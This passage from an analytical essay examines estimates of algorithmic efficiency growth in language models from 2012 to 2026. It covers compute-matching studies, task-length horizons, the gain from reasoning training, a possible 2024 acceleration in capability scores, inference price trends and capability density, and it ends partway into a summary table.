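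Scher's overall forecast was more cautious than his title. He expected about 20-fold catch-up progress in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached level 65 of the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. As a test, Scher predicted that some model would reach the same level with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP by 29 September 2026. His critic predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a reduction of about 13 times. Scher expected the index's mix of benchmarks to change, so checking either forecast requires scores on the 2025 version.

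*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, combines his result with older ones and gives the historical rate as 3 to 60 times a year. The 3 comes from pre-training between 2012 and 2023 and the 60 from catch-up between 2023 and 2025, so the range reflects both disagreement about the rate and differences in what the studies measured.

### Estimates from task length

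METR's time horizon, another measure of capability, is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used it to estimate efficiency growth from 2019 to 2025, when the horizon doubled about every seven months.

Their reasoning resembles that of Ho and colleagues. They assume that the horizon Y is a power of effective compute. With C for training compute and A for algorithmic efficiency,

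log Y = α + γ × (log A + log C)

The yearly growth of A is then the growth of the horizon divided by γ, minus the growth of training compute.

The researchers estimated γ at about 0.45 by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. At that value, doubling compute makes the horizon about 37% longer. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3 times a year, which requires effective compute to grow about 14 times a year. They estimated the growth of compute from the non-Chinese models in METR's data for which Epoch AI had estimates. They then calculated that efficiency grew 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37. Anson Ho's table for Epoch AI rounds this to 3, with an interval of 2 to 40.

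The estimate includes gains from post-training and covers software tasks of practical value, yet it is no higher than the estimates from pre-training loss. This weakens the idea that including post-training must raise the rate far above 3. However, the interval is too wide to rule out a much higher rate, and the estimate averages recent progress with much older progress over a seven-year span.

The slope γ is also uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues measured the horizons of the Llama models directly, but less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the rest from benchmark scores. The gains from compute seemed to level off in the largest models. They suggest that this may be because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, whereas developers who scale up over the years usually add data as well as parameters. Adjusting for this with the Chinchilla loss formula made the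 relation straighter. Ho and colleagues also took k from Llama families, but without this adjustment, so the same imbalance may affect their result.

Both studies avoid part of the selection bias that Whitfill identified in the 2024 estimate. They measure the effect of compute among models with the same algorithms, so differences in skill between laboratories cannot distort that measurement. Those differences can still affect which models appear at the frontier each year.

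Whitfill and colleagues also predict when efficiency growth should change, assuming that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments and that new ideas become harder to find. In their model, efficiency grows at a steady rate if experimental compute does. If experimental compute grew half as fast, efficiency would eventually grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year instead of 3.5. A lasting acceleration would require research budgets to grow faster, or some input that the model leaves out, such as AI systems that do research.

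### Ho's judgement of 2026

A simpler check compares two models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an openly released reasoning model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU. In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho cites an estimate of how much compute older methods would have needed to reach that score, based on the relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. The estimate implies that efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, which compounds to between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold over five years. Because it relies on one test and covers 2020 to 2025 as a whole, it cannot show whether growth was steady or sped up recently.

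Ho's best guess for current progress, counting all training compute including post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He based this on the published estimates, not a new measurement, and says it might change from day to day. The interval would be wider at the 95% level that most of the studies use.

Ho also gives a reason to doubt the figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so efficiency growth of 10 times a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient. Their designs do not seem different enough to explain this. Ho thinks better data and efficiency gains that grow with scale account for much of the difference, but he is not convinced that they account for all of it.

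Ho does not claim that the yearly growth factor rose from 3 to 10, but he writes in a note that progress may have sped up and that he is uncertain how fast software improved before the recent growth of post-training. The main estimate he knows of for post-training is an informal one from Anthropic, a factor of 3 a year, published without any reasoning. Multiplying it by 3 for pre-training gives 9, but gains measured separately often overlap, and nobody has measured these two together. Total efficiency growth could still have risen while pre-training kept its old pace, because post-training contributed little before 2022 and its later gains would have added to those from pre-training.

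### Models released in 2026

These estimates all use models released by the end of 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Karthik Tadepalli, October 2026) still took its efficiency rates from studies of earlier models and noted that sources disagree by a factor of ten. The paper simulated whether AI research could speed itself up indefinitely with no additional chips or staff. Research sped up indefinitely in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

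Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimate the score that the best models reach. If models from a later year reach the same score with less compute, the reduction gives an efficiency gain, much as in the matching approach but with far more models. Their own aim is to predict scores from a compute budget and to detect when that relation shifts.

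## Reasoning models and the faster rise in capability scores since 2024

The best models' capability scores have risen about twice as fast since 2024 as in the years just before. If training compute kept growing at its old pace, better algorithms and data must explain the speedup, and algorithmic efficiency must have grown several times faster than before. But the speedup began at about the time the first reasoning models appeared, and these models use compute in ways that the usual estimates leave out.

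### The gain from reasoning training

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and the full o1 in December. It probably made o1 by adding reasoning training to GPT-4o, an ordinary language model. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain from this training.

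They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1's score, then divided that by GPT-4o's training compute. This gave a gain of about 9-fold on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. They repeated the calculation for two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and for other reasoning models, including the later o3.

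They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added. The gains in both families were between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. For Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok, they had too few models to fit a curve.

The GPT models differ in their algorithms as well as their compute. Fitting a curve to their scores attributes all the improvement to compute, and so underestimates the compute needed to match o1. Ho and Berg therefore warn that they may have underestimated the gain. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 could overestimate it, because OpenAI may have built o3 on the newer GPT-4.1.

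When the gain from reasoning training is very large, the pre-training run that would match it isn't possible, because there isn't enough text. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further and lists reinforcement learning on checkable answers among changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". That seems too strong where a reasoning model and an ordinary one reach similar scores. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, scores 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-4.5, OpenAI's last large model without reasoning training, scores 137.6. DeepSeek-R1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. GPT-4.5 took more than GPT-5, for which Epoch AI's central estimate is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so DeepSeek-R1 needed perhaps a sixteenth as much compute as GPT-4.5, or less. Other differences between the two companies' methods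 contributed to this gap. The essay's objection is stronger for scores that no ordinary model has come near.

### Tasks without a gain, and the cost of longer answers

Reasoning models did no better on average than their non-reasoning counterparts on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked. They gained more than five percentage points on most of the others. They gained little or nothing on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly also found minimal improvement in personal writing and text editing with o1-preview.

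Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, and a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem far more easily than it can judge a story. Ho and Berg think this explains only part of the pattern. Reasoning models also do better on one test of visual physics, and several beat GPT-4.5 on a test of open-ended, creative answers.

Ho and Berg estimate that the additional training took less than 20% of the original model's training compute for the models they studied. Running reasoning models takes much more compute than running earlier models, because they write so much before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without its "extended thinking" mode, and that mode multiplied the number by a further 10 to 20. An answer in that mode could therefore take 20 to 60 times as many tokens as one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

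Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the same model with extended thinking on or off, Ho and Berg could separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers. Each contributed roughly half of the gain. If the two effects multiply, a tenfold gain consists of about threefold from training and threefold from longer answers. The gain from training is an ordinary saving in training compute, while the gain from longer answers replaces training compute with compute that the user pays for on every question.

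### The break in spring 2024

In a 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues tested for a change of pace across the whole field by fitting two connected straight lines to the capability scores of frontier models. The lines fitted the data best when they met in April 2024. The top scores rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. The researchers had decided to count an acceleration only if the slope at least doubled, so the result fell just short of their threshold.

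Ho and colleagues also tested the procedure on simulated scores. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. But when the simulated pace never changed, it falsely flagged an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

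Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits similar lines to 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. The break again fell in April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 index points a year. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

Two connected lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using scores that penalise extra parameters. The odds in favour of two lines were 13.5 to 1 on one such score and 5.7 to 1 on a stricter one. These odds are probably too high, because both scores count the date where the lines meet as one parameter, although Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates when fitting them. Epoch AI didn't compare the two lines with a smooth curve.

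Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of trend to capability scores, including straight lines, exponential curves and curves that reach infinity at a finite date. It judged each trend by how well it predicted scores in the six months after the data used to fit it. This guards against choosing a trend that fits past scores well but predicts later ones poorly.

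Researchers found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on three of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across these three, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so the data don't determine an exact rate.

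The fourth measure, from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. The measure also had only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

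In September 2026 Epoch AI repeated the comparison for its index with newer models:

| Analysis | Slower pace | Faster pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, connected lines | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, connected lines | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, separate lines | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.2 |

The three analyses use largely the same benchmark scores, so their agreement shows only that the result doesn't depend much on the fitting method. On METR's tasks, which provide a partly separate check, Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, with a break in October 2024.

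### A one-off jump or a steeper slope

The break in the index comes in spring 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, o1, but it is still compatible with a change that began with o1. The early date may only be a result of fitting two lines that have to meet, since such lines can follow a sudden jump in September only by bending months earlier. In Epoch AI's separate fits, the reasoning line starts at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when the line for non-reasoning models is at about 132.6. Extended backwards, the steeper reasoning line meets the other in early February 2024.

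A single jump of the size Ho and Berg estimated would not explain the scores since then. Based on the 2025 paper's estimate, tenfold more compute is worth roughly 9 points on the public index. The ordinary line, extended to mid-September 2026, reaches about 145.5. Adding 9 points gives about 155, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that month, according to Epoch AI. A one-off 100-fold gain, the top of Ho and Berg's range, would come close.

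The slope is also steep when the jump is excluded. From o1 in December 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, both reasoning models, the best score rose from 142.7 to 162.5, or 13 points a year, about twice the earlier rate. Growth does not appear to have sped up further, since Astra's score of 166 is almost exactly on the trend line fitted to reasoning models up to June 2026.

The faster growth may be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay from 2026, estimates that METR's time horizon is growing about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. A lab could expand this training tenfold at little extra cost when it used a few percent of the budget, but once it uses half, it can grow hardly faster than the budget. Index scores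 up to September 2026 don't show the predicted slowdown.

### From capability growth to efficiency growth

The formula C = k log F + b also allows a rough calculation of separate efficiency rates for the years before and after the break, though Ho and colleagues did not make it. If capability rises by s units a year, effective compute grows by a factor of exp(s/k), where k is the capability that extra compute buys. Suppose that training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, which is at the top of Epoch AI's range for frontier models. Then

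annual efficiency factor = exp(s/k) / 5.

With k at its average of 0.168, the factor is 1.6 before the break and 12 after it. Doubling the slope has such a large effect because the slope is in an exponent. The later factor is exp(0.337/k) times the earlier one, where 0.337 is the difference between the slopes. This ratio depends strongly on k but not on how fast compute grew, as long as compute grew at the same rate in both periods.

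| k | Factor before the break | Factor after the break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (LLaMA 2) | 1.2 | 6.3 | 5 |
| 0.168 (average) | 1.6 | 12 | 7 |
| 0.12 (LLaMA 3.1) | 3.8 | 62 | 17 |

The public index gives similar results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 on the paper's scale and 130 on the index, while GPT-5 scores 2.65 and 150, so a k of 0.168 corresponds to about 4 index points. With that value, the slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points give factors of 1.6 and 9.5. The separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models give factors of 1.0 and about 7.

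A factor of 1.0 is probably too low, because it would mean that the methods behind ordinary models did not improve between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, scores 129 on the index and was trained with about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while GPT-4 scores 126 and was trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Together, the higher score and lower compute imply that efficiency grew about threefold a year between the two models. The low factor more likely comes from the assumption that compute grew fivefold a year.

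The compute estimates listed by Epoch AI support that explanation. They are 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023, 2.7 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 in August 2025. Each model had the highest score at its release, yet compute grew only 1.2-fold a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.2-fold a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. When calculated from these models instead of the trend lines, efficiency grew 2.2-fold a year in the first interval and 38-fold a year in the second.

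Three models are too few to establish a rate, and the estimate for GPT-5 could be wrong by a factor of three either way. That alone could put the later figure anywhere from 14 to about 110. Even so, the obvious objection, that faster compute growth explains the break, seems to get the direction of the assumption's error wrong. To explain the whole break, training compute would have had to grow about 37-fold a year after April 2024.

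Growth in compute may have picked up again in 2026. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* speculates that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos on about 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly in line with the long-run compute trend. If so, part of the recent rise in scores comes from larger training runs, and an estimate of efficiency growth that assumes compute kept growing at its 2023 to 2025 rate would be too high for 2026.

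### Post-training compute

Some of Epoch AI's estimates of training compute include a figure or a guess for post-training:

| Model | Post-training compute as a share of pre-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 22% | estimates for the separate training stages |
| gpt-oss-120b | at least 10% | assumption that OpenAI trained it much like o3 |
| Grok 4 | 10% to 100% | comparison with o3 and a slide from xAI's launch |
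| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1% to 100% | assumption |

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI also put more of its effort into post-training with GPT-5, which is a smaller model than GPT-4.5. Post-training's share has probably risen since o1, but only DeepSeek's figure is based on a reconstruction of each stage.

Suppose post-training compute grew from almost nothing to the same size as pre-training compute over two years, and the compute estimates left it out. Total training compute would have grown by an extra factor of 2, or 1.4 a year, and the efficiency factor after the break would fall from 12 to about 8.5. Post-training would have to use more than 50 times as much compute as pre-training to bring that factor down to 1.6. Compute used to generate synthetic data would add to the total, but no published estimate suggests a total that large.

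### Compute spent on each answer

Longer answers could account for much more of the break. Epoch AI's table lists scores for many models at high reasoning settings, including GPT-5 at "high" and Claude Opus 4.5 with 32,000 tokens for thinking. The scores before September 2024 come from models that could not use extra compute in this way, so the trend compares models that answer almost at once with models that generate thousands of tokens before answering.

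If longer answers accounted for half of the acceleration, as they did for half of the gain in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the efficiency factor would rise from 1.6 to 4.4 a year, or about 2.7-fold instead of sevenfold. But Ho and Berg's estimate of half comes from one pair of models in early 2025, and the share may have changed since. A proper test would score each new model with the same limit on tokens. Of Epoch AI's four measures, WeirdML V2 is perhaps the closest to this, since it allows five attempts and no tools, and it is the only one that shows no acceleration.

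### A change in the return to compute

The value of k comes from Meta's Llama models, none of which had reasoning training. On the current index, these models score between about 96 and 129, while the record-setting reasoning models score 137 or higher. The conversion therefore applies k to scores above the range in which researchers measured it.

If reasoning training makes capability rise more steeply with compute, the same growth in compute produces faster progress. A k of 0.33 after the break, about twice the old value, would explain the whole change in slope even if efficiency still grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Testing this would require training reasoning models of several sizes with the same recipe.

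Equal gaps between index scores may also not represent equal gaps in capability. *General capability*, an essay on how to measure progress, compares the index with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. The distance between two scores depends on the modelling assumptions behind the scale, so a trend that bends on one scale could be straight on another. Converting scores to compute solves this only if k is the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

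### Checkable tasks and the choice of dates

The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming tasks, where developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. The leading model differs even between mathematics and programming. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 164 on its software index, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. An efficiency factor of 12 would describe the compute needed for a given score on this mix of tasks, and the factor for writing or recognising places could be much lower.

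Researchers also chose the date of the break, and the split between reasoning models and the rest, after seeing the scores. In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI for simplicity counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the two groups differ by date almost as much as by method. Developers changed several things in those months, including the amount of reinforcement learning and the compute used to produce answers, and the fits cannot separate the effects of these changes.

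The slow period before the break may have been unusual. In the data behind Epoch AI's connected lines, the best score rose from 109 in December 2021, with Google's GLaM, to 126 in March 2023, with GPT-4. That is about 13 points a year, nearly the same pace as after 2024. Over the next thirteen months, the best score rose by only 1.5 points. The scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and GPT-4's large training run probably accounts for much of the early rise. But a comparison that begins with GPT-4 starts just after a large jump, which makes the following year look slow and the return to roughly the earlier pace look like an acceleration.

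Even without this problem, the statistical uncertainty is large. If the slope started at 11 points a year and rose by a factor of 1.3, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, the annual efficiency factor would have slightly more than doubled. If the slope started at 6 points a year and rose by a factor of 3.1, the efficiency factor would have grown about 23-fold.

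## Inference prices and capability per parameter

Running a finished model is known as inference, and developers usually charge for it by the token. The price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply since 2022, and so has the number of parameters a model needs to reach that level. Better algorithms contributed to both trends, but neither trend measures training compute. The price of an answer is roughly

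price = operations per token × tokens per answer × cost per operation × markup.

The price of inference can fall without any improvement in the model. Operations per token rise with the number of parameters the model uses, but the cost per operation depends on the chips and how busy the provider keeps them, and the markup depends on competition.

Shrinking a model does not reduce training compute by a fixed ratio either. If developers keep parameters and training data in the Chinchilla proportion, a method that halves the parameters needed for some score also halves the data, so training compute falls to a quarter. If they train the smaller model on more text, training compute may not fall at all. These series are still useful for comparing growth rates because some of them cover an earlier and a later period with the same method.

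### From falling prices to an algorithmic rate

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the part of the price fall that comes from algorithms. (Hans Gundlach also led the experiments on LSTMs and transformers.) They collected token prices for April 2024 to late 2025 from archived copies of the Artificial Analysis website, using the cheapest provider for each model. They multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it used to complete a benchmark, so a reasoning model's long answers count towards its price.

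They then fitted the logarithm of that price to the benchmark score and the date. Their main fits leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. Among the remaining models, the price of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on OTIS Mock AIME. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the estimate was a 4.7-fold fall a year, but the 90% interval of 0.7 to 32 includes values below 1, which mean rising prices.

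To reduce the influence of competition, the researchers repeated the fits using only openly released models. Any provider can run these models, so their prices should stay close to hardware costs. Finally, the researchers divided out the fall in hardware prices, which they estimated at 30% a year, a factor of 1.43.

| Models included | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier models | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) |
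| Open frontier models | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) |
| Open frontier models, hardware divided out | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |
| All open models, hardware divided out | 0.85 (0.43 to 1.7) | 1.9 (0.96 to 3.6) |

These are annual factors with 90% intervals. The published rate of about 3 times a year comes from the third row. That rate depends heavily on the choice of models, since the last row shows no clear progress on GPQA Diamond once the fit includes open models away from the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers design many of those models for other goals, such as speed.

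The hardware correction matters less. If performance per dollar rises 30% a year, as the title of the researchers' source suggests, the divisor is 1.3 and the rate is about 3.5. They also point to a similar figure from a study of energy efficiency, a 3.1-fold gain with hardware held constant. But that gain built up between 2023 and 2025, which is about 1.8-fold a year.

Their fits give one rate for the whole period, which leaves open whether progress sped up within it.

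### Prices before and after January 2024

Epoch AI covered a longer period in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). For each of six tests, it used the scores of well-known models such as GPT-4 as target levels and listed the later models that reached each level at a new low price per token. The price fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The median was 50-fold a year across all the data and 200-fold using only data since January 2024, which looks like a large acceleration.

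The fastest price declines come from the lists that cover the shortest periods. Of the 21 performance levels in Epoch AI's table, eleven have lists that begin before November 2023, and their median rate of decline is about 16-fold a year. Five have lists that begin in 2024, with a median of about 700-fold a year, and each of these covers less than nine months. For example, the price of GPT-4o's level of performance on GPQA Diamond fell from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to $0.12 in December. Extrapolated to a full year, that 62-fold fall in seven months is about 1,200-fold, or about 900-fold using Epoch AI's fitted trend line.

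Comparing the same levels before and after the end of 2023 avoids this problem. The table uses Epoch AI's prices for the eleven older levels. It shows the factor by which each price fell per year, from the first price to the last new low of 2023 and from that low to the end of the list.

| Test and level | To late 2023 | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, GPT-3 | 17 | 3.5 |
| MMLU, GPT-3.5 | 34 | 14 |
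| MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.3 | 14 |
| MMLU, GPT-4 | 4.1 | 34 |
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 | 4.1 | 79 |
| MATH-500, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39 | 14 |
| MATH Level 5, GPT-4 | 9.9 | 79 |
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39 | 5.3 |
| HumanEval, GPT-4 | 410 | 17 |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.3 | 14 |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 | 4.1 | 370 |

The price decline sped up at six levels and slowed at five, and the median rate rose only from 10-fold to 14-fold a year. These rates are rough because each is calculated from two prices, but they suggest that the jump from 50-fold to 200-fold mostly reflects which levels and dates were included in the median.

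Competition could explain much of the pattern that remains. Prices at GPT-4's level mostly fell faster after 2023. Through 2023, the only cheaper models at that level in the table were OpenAI's own. In 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral undercut it. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, an essay that uses similar data, notes an irregular price trend around May 2024 and suggests that cheap open models may have forced other developers to charge less. Prices of open models fell more slowly and more evenly. The irregularity is close in time to the April 2024 break in capability scores, but a price war would produce it without any change in algorithms.

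### A price index for the whole market

The studies discussed so far track the cheapest models at each capability level. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead estimates how the typical posted price changes at constant capability, scoring models on 64 benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or 1.7-fold. Even the lowest price among models above the 75th percentile of capability fell only 2.3-fold a year, so averaging over the market does not fully explain the difference from the other studies.

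All of the index's fall came in 2025, at about 2.4-fold a year, and the index was roughly flat from January to July 2026. Zhu also cites an OECD index that fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, the same annual rate. The two indices cover different products, so joining them is risky, but neither the matching rates nor the flat months of 2026 suggest an acceleration.

Zhu also tested how much the result depends on the capability scale. Six benchmarks showed signs of contamination, meaning that some models may have seen the questions in training. Removing these benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, and the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.998. But in the variant that treats the scores as exact, the estimated yearly fall in price shrank from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 1.5. Efficiency estimates based on capability scores also depend on how far apart the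 models score.

Price per token can mislead when newer models write more tokens, so Zhu also estimated the price per completed task. The first version of the paper reported that this price had stopped falling. The revised version withdraws that result, because even the direction of the trend depends on the method and the window:

| Method | Period | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
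|---|---|---|---|
| One fit for all months | April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +330% |
| Rolling 7-month fits | September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +480% |
| Rolling 13-month fits | March to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

Artificial Analysis measured the number of tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. The data therefore cannot show whether the price per task rose or fell. They also do not contradict a 2026 estimate by Emberson and Roodman for Epoch AI that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate.

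### Capability density

Counting parameters removes the effects of chip prices and markups. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters.

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its benchmark performance. To find this number, the researchers trained models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a scaling law to their loss on the answers to benchmark questions. A second curve, fitted with larger models, converts that loss into a benchmark score. A model with a density of 2 performs as well as a reference model twice its size.

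Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open models on five benchmarks, using only models without post-training. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, equivalent to 12-fold growth a year, a trend they named the "Densing Law". A later version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 51 models released from February 2023 to April 2025. Its doubling time is 3.5 months, or 11-fold growth a year, according to Tsinghua University, where most of the team works. The newer data therefore show no sign of faster growth, although a study of models without post-training would miss gains from reasoning training.

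Xiao and colleagues do report an earlier acceleration. They fitted separate lines to densities from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The logarithm of the highest density rose by 0.0048 a day before the release and 0.0073 a day afterwards, about 50% faster. The highest density therefore grew by a factor of 5.8 a year before the release and 14 a year afterwards, and its doubling time fell from 144 days to 95.

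This is the clearest before-and-after comparison among these series, but it is weak. It uses only MMLU, and the main text gives neither an uncertainty interval for the slopes nor a test of the difference between them. The earlier slope is particularly doubtful. Xiao and colleagues began their main analysis in February 2023 because most older open models could not score meaningfully on the benchmarks used. Near the level of guessing, the curve that links loss to scores is almost flat, so a small error in a score produces a large error in the estimate of effective parameters.

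The trend also depends on the task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested the factual recall of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If density had doubled every 3.5 months on this test, models of the same size would have gained about 15 percentage points a year. They gained about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that newer models reason better for their size but do not store facts more efficiently.

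### Smaller models, longer training

Density can rise because developers train small models on more text, which uses more training compute, not less. The scaling law for loss shows the size of this trade. Suppose that its exponents for parameters and data are both one third, close to published values, and that a developer starts from the best split between the two. To reach the same loss with smaller models, the developer needs the following:

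| Parameters | Training data | Training compute | Compute per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 14 | 3.6 | 1/4 |
| 1/8 | no amount is enough | | |

Halving a model's size makes sense for a company that expects many users, since it takes about a fifth more training compute but saves half the compute on every token afterwards. Meta moved in this direction, training Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and, about 14 months later, Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth in density to larger and better training datasets. ChatGPT's success gave developers a reason to care more about the cost of inference, so part of the acceleration after its release may come from training smaller models for longer. But density rose from below 0.1 for Llama 1 to about 3 for the best models of 2024, and under the scaling law above,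 longer training alone could not produce a 30-fold rise.

Reasoning models make the opposite trade, reaching a given score with less training compute but more tokens per answer. Counting those tokens, as Gundlach and colleagues did, avoids mistaking longer answers for greater efficiency. Their price data also cover almost exactly the period when capability scores rose faster.

Even so, their rate of about 3-fold a year does not show whether training efficiency grew faster. Read directly as growth in training efficiency, it matches the older estimates for language models. If developers had kept the Chinchilla proportion and the whole gain had come from smaller models, the training compute needed for a given capability would have fallen about 9-fold a year, close to the recent estimates from capability scores. But the same conversion applied to the 11-fold yearly growth in density gives a 120-fold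 yearly fall in training compute, which is hard to believe and suggests that developers moved far from that proportion. The price and density series therefore provide no independent support for faster growth in training efficiency since 2024, though they do not rule it out.

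## The estimates on one scale, with their uncertainty

The most direct claim that algorithmic efficiency now grows faster comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he wrote that a 2020 paper by his team had put algorithmic progress at about 1.68 times a year. He added that the rate had "probably sped up significantly since" and guessed that it was now about 4 times a year.

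The 1.68 is Hernandez and Brown's measurement for image classifiers. The 4 is Amodei's guess about language models, which he gives without a dataset or interval. The two also seem to measure different things. Amodei says that the 1.68 leaves out "efficiency and hardware", and his own curve plots performance against dollars, so both new chips and new algorithms shift it. Later in the essay he treats the 4 as a historical trend in costs. If the 4 includes hardware, and hardware performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, algorithms contribute a factor of about 3 a year.

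Amodei's one example is the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost users about a tenth as much. That price fell 6.3-fold a year, but prices also depend on chips and competition. Amodei adds that AI companies regularly find "compute multipliers", often of about 1.2, sometimes of 2 and once in a while of 10. Efficiency would grow about fourfold a year with one multiplier of 2 and four of 1.2 each year, or with a single multiplier of 10 every 20 months. He doesn't say how many Anthropic finds, so outsiders cannot check the total.

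Amodei's guess also helps his argument that DeepSeek's cheaply trained V3 model was only an expected point on the cost curve, because a faster normal trend makes that easier to believe. Still, he has seen training results that no outside researcher has, so his guess deserves some weight.

### The main estimates side by side

| Estimate | Years of data | Domain and measure | Method | Annual factor | Interval | Kind of interval |
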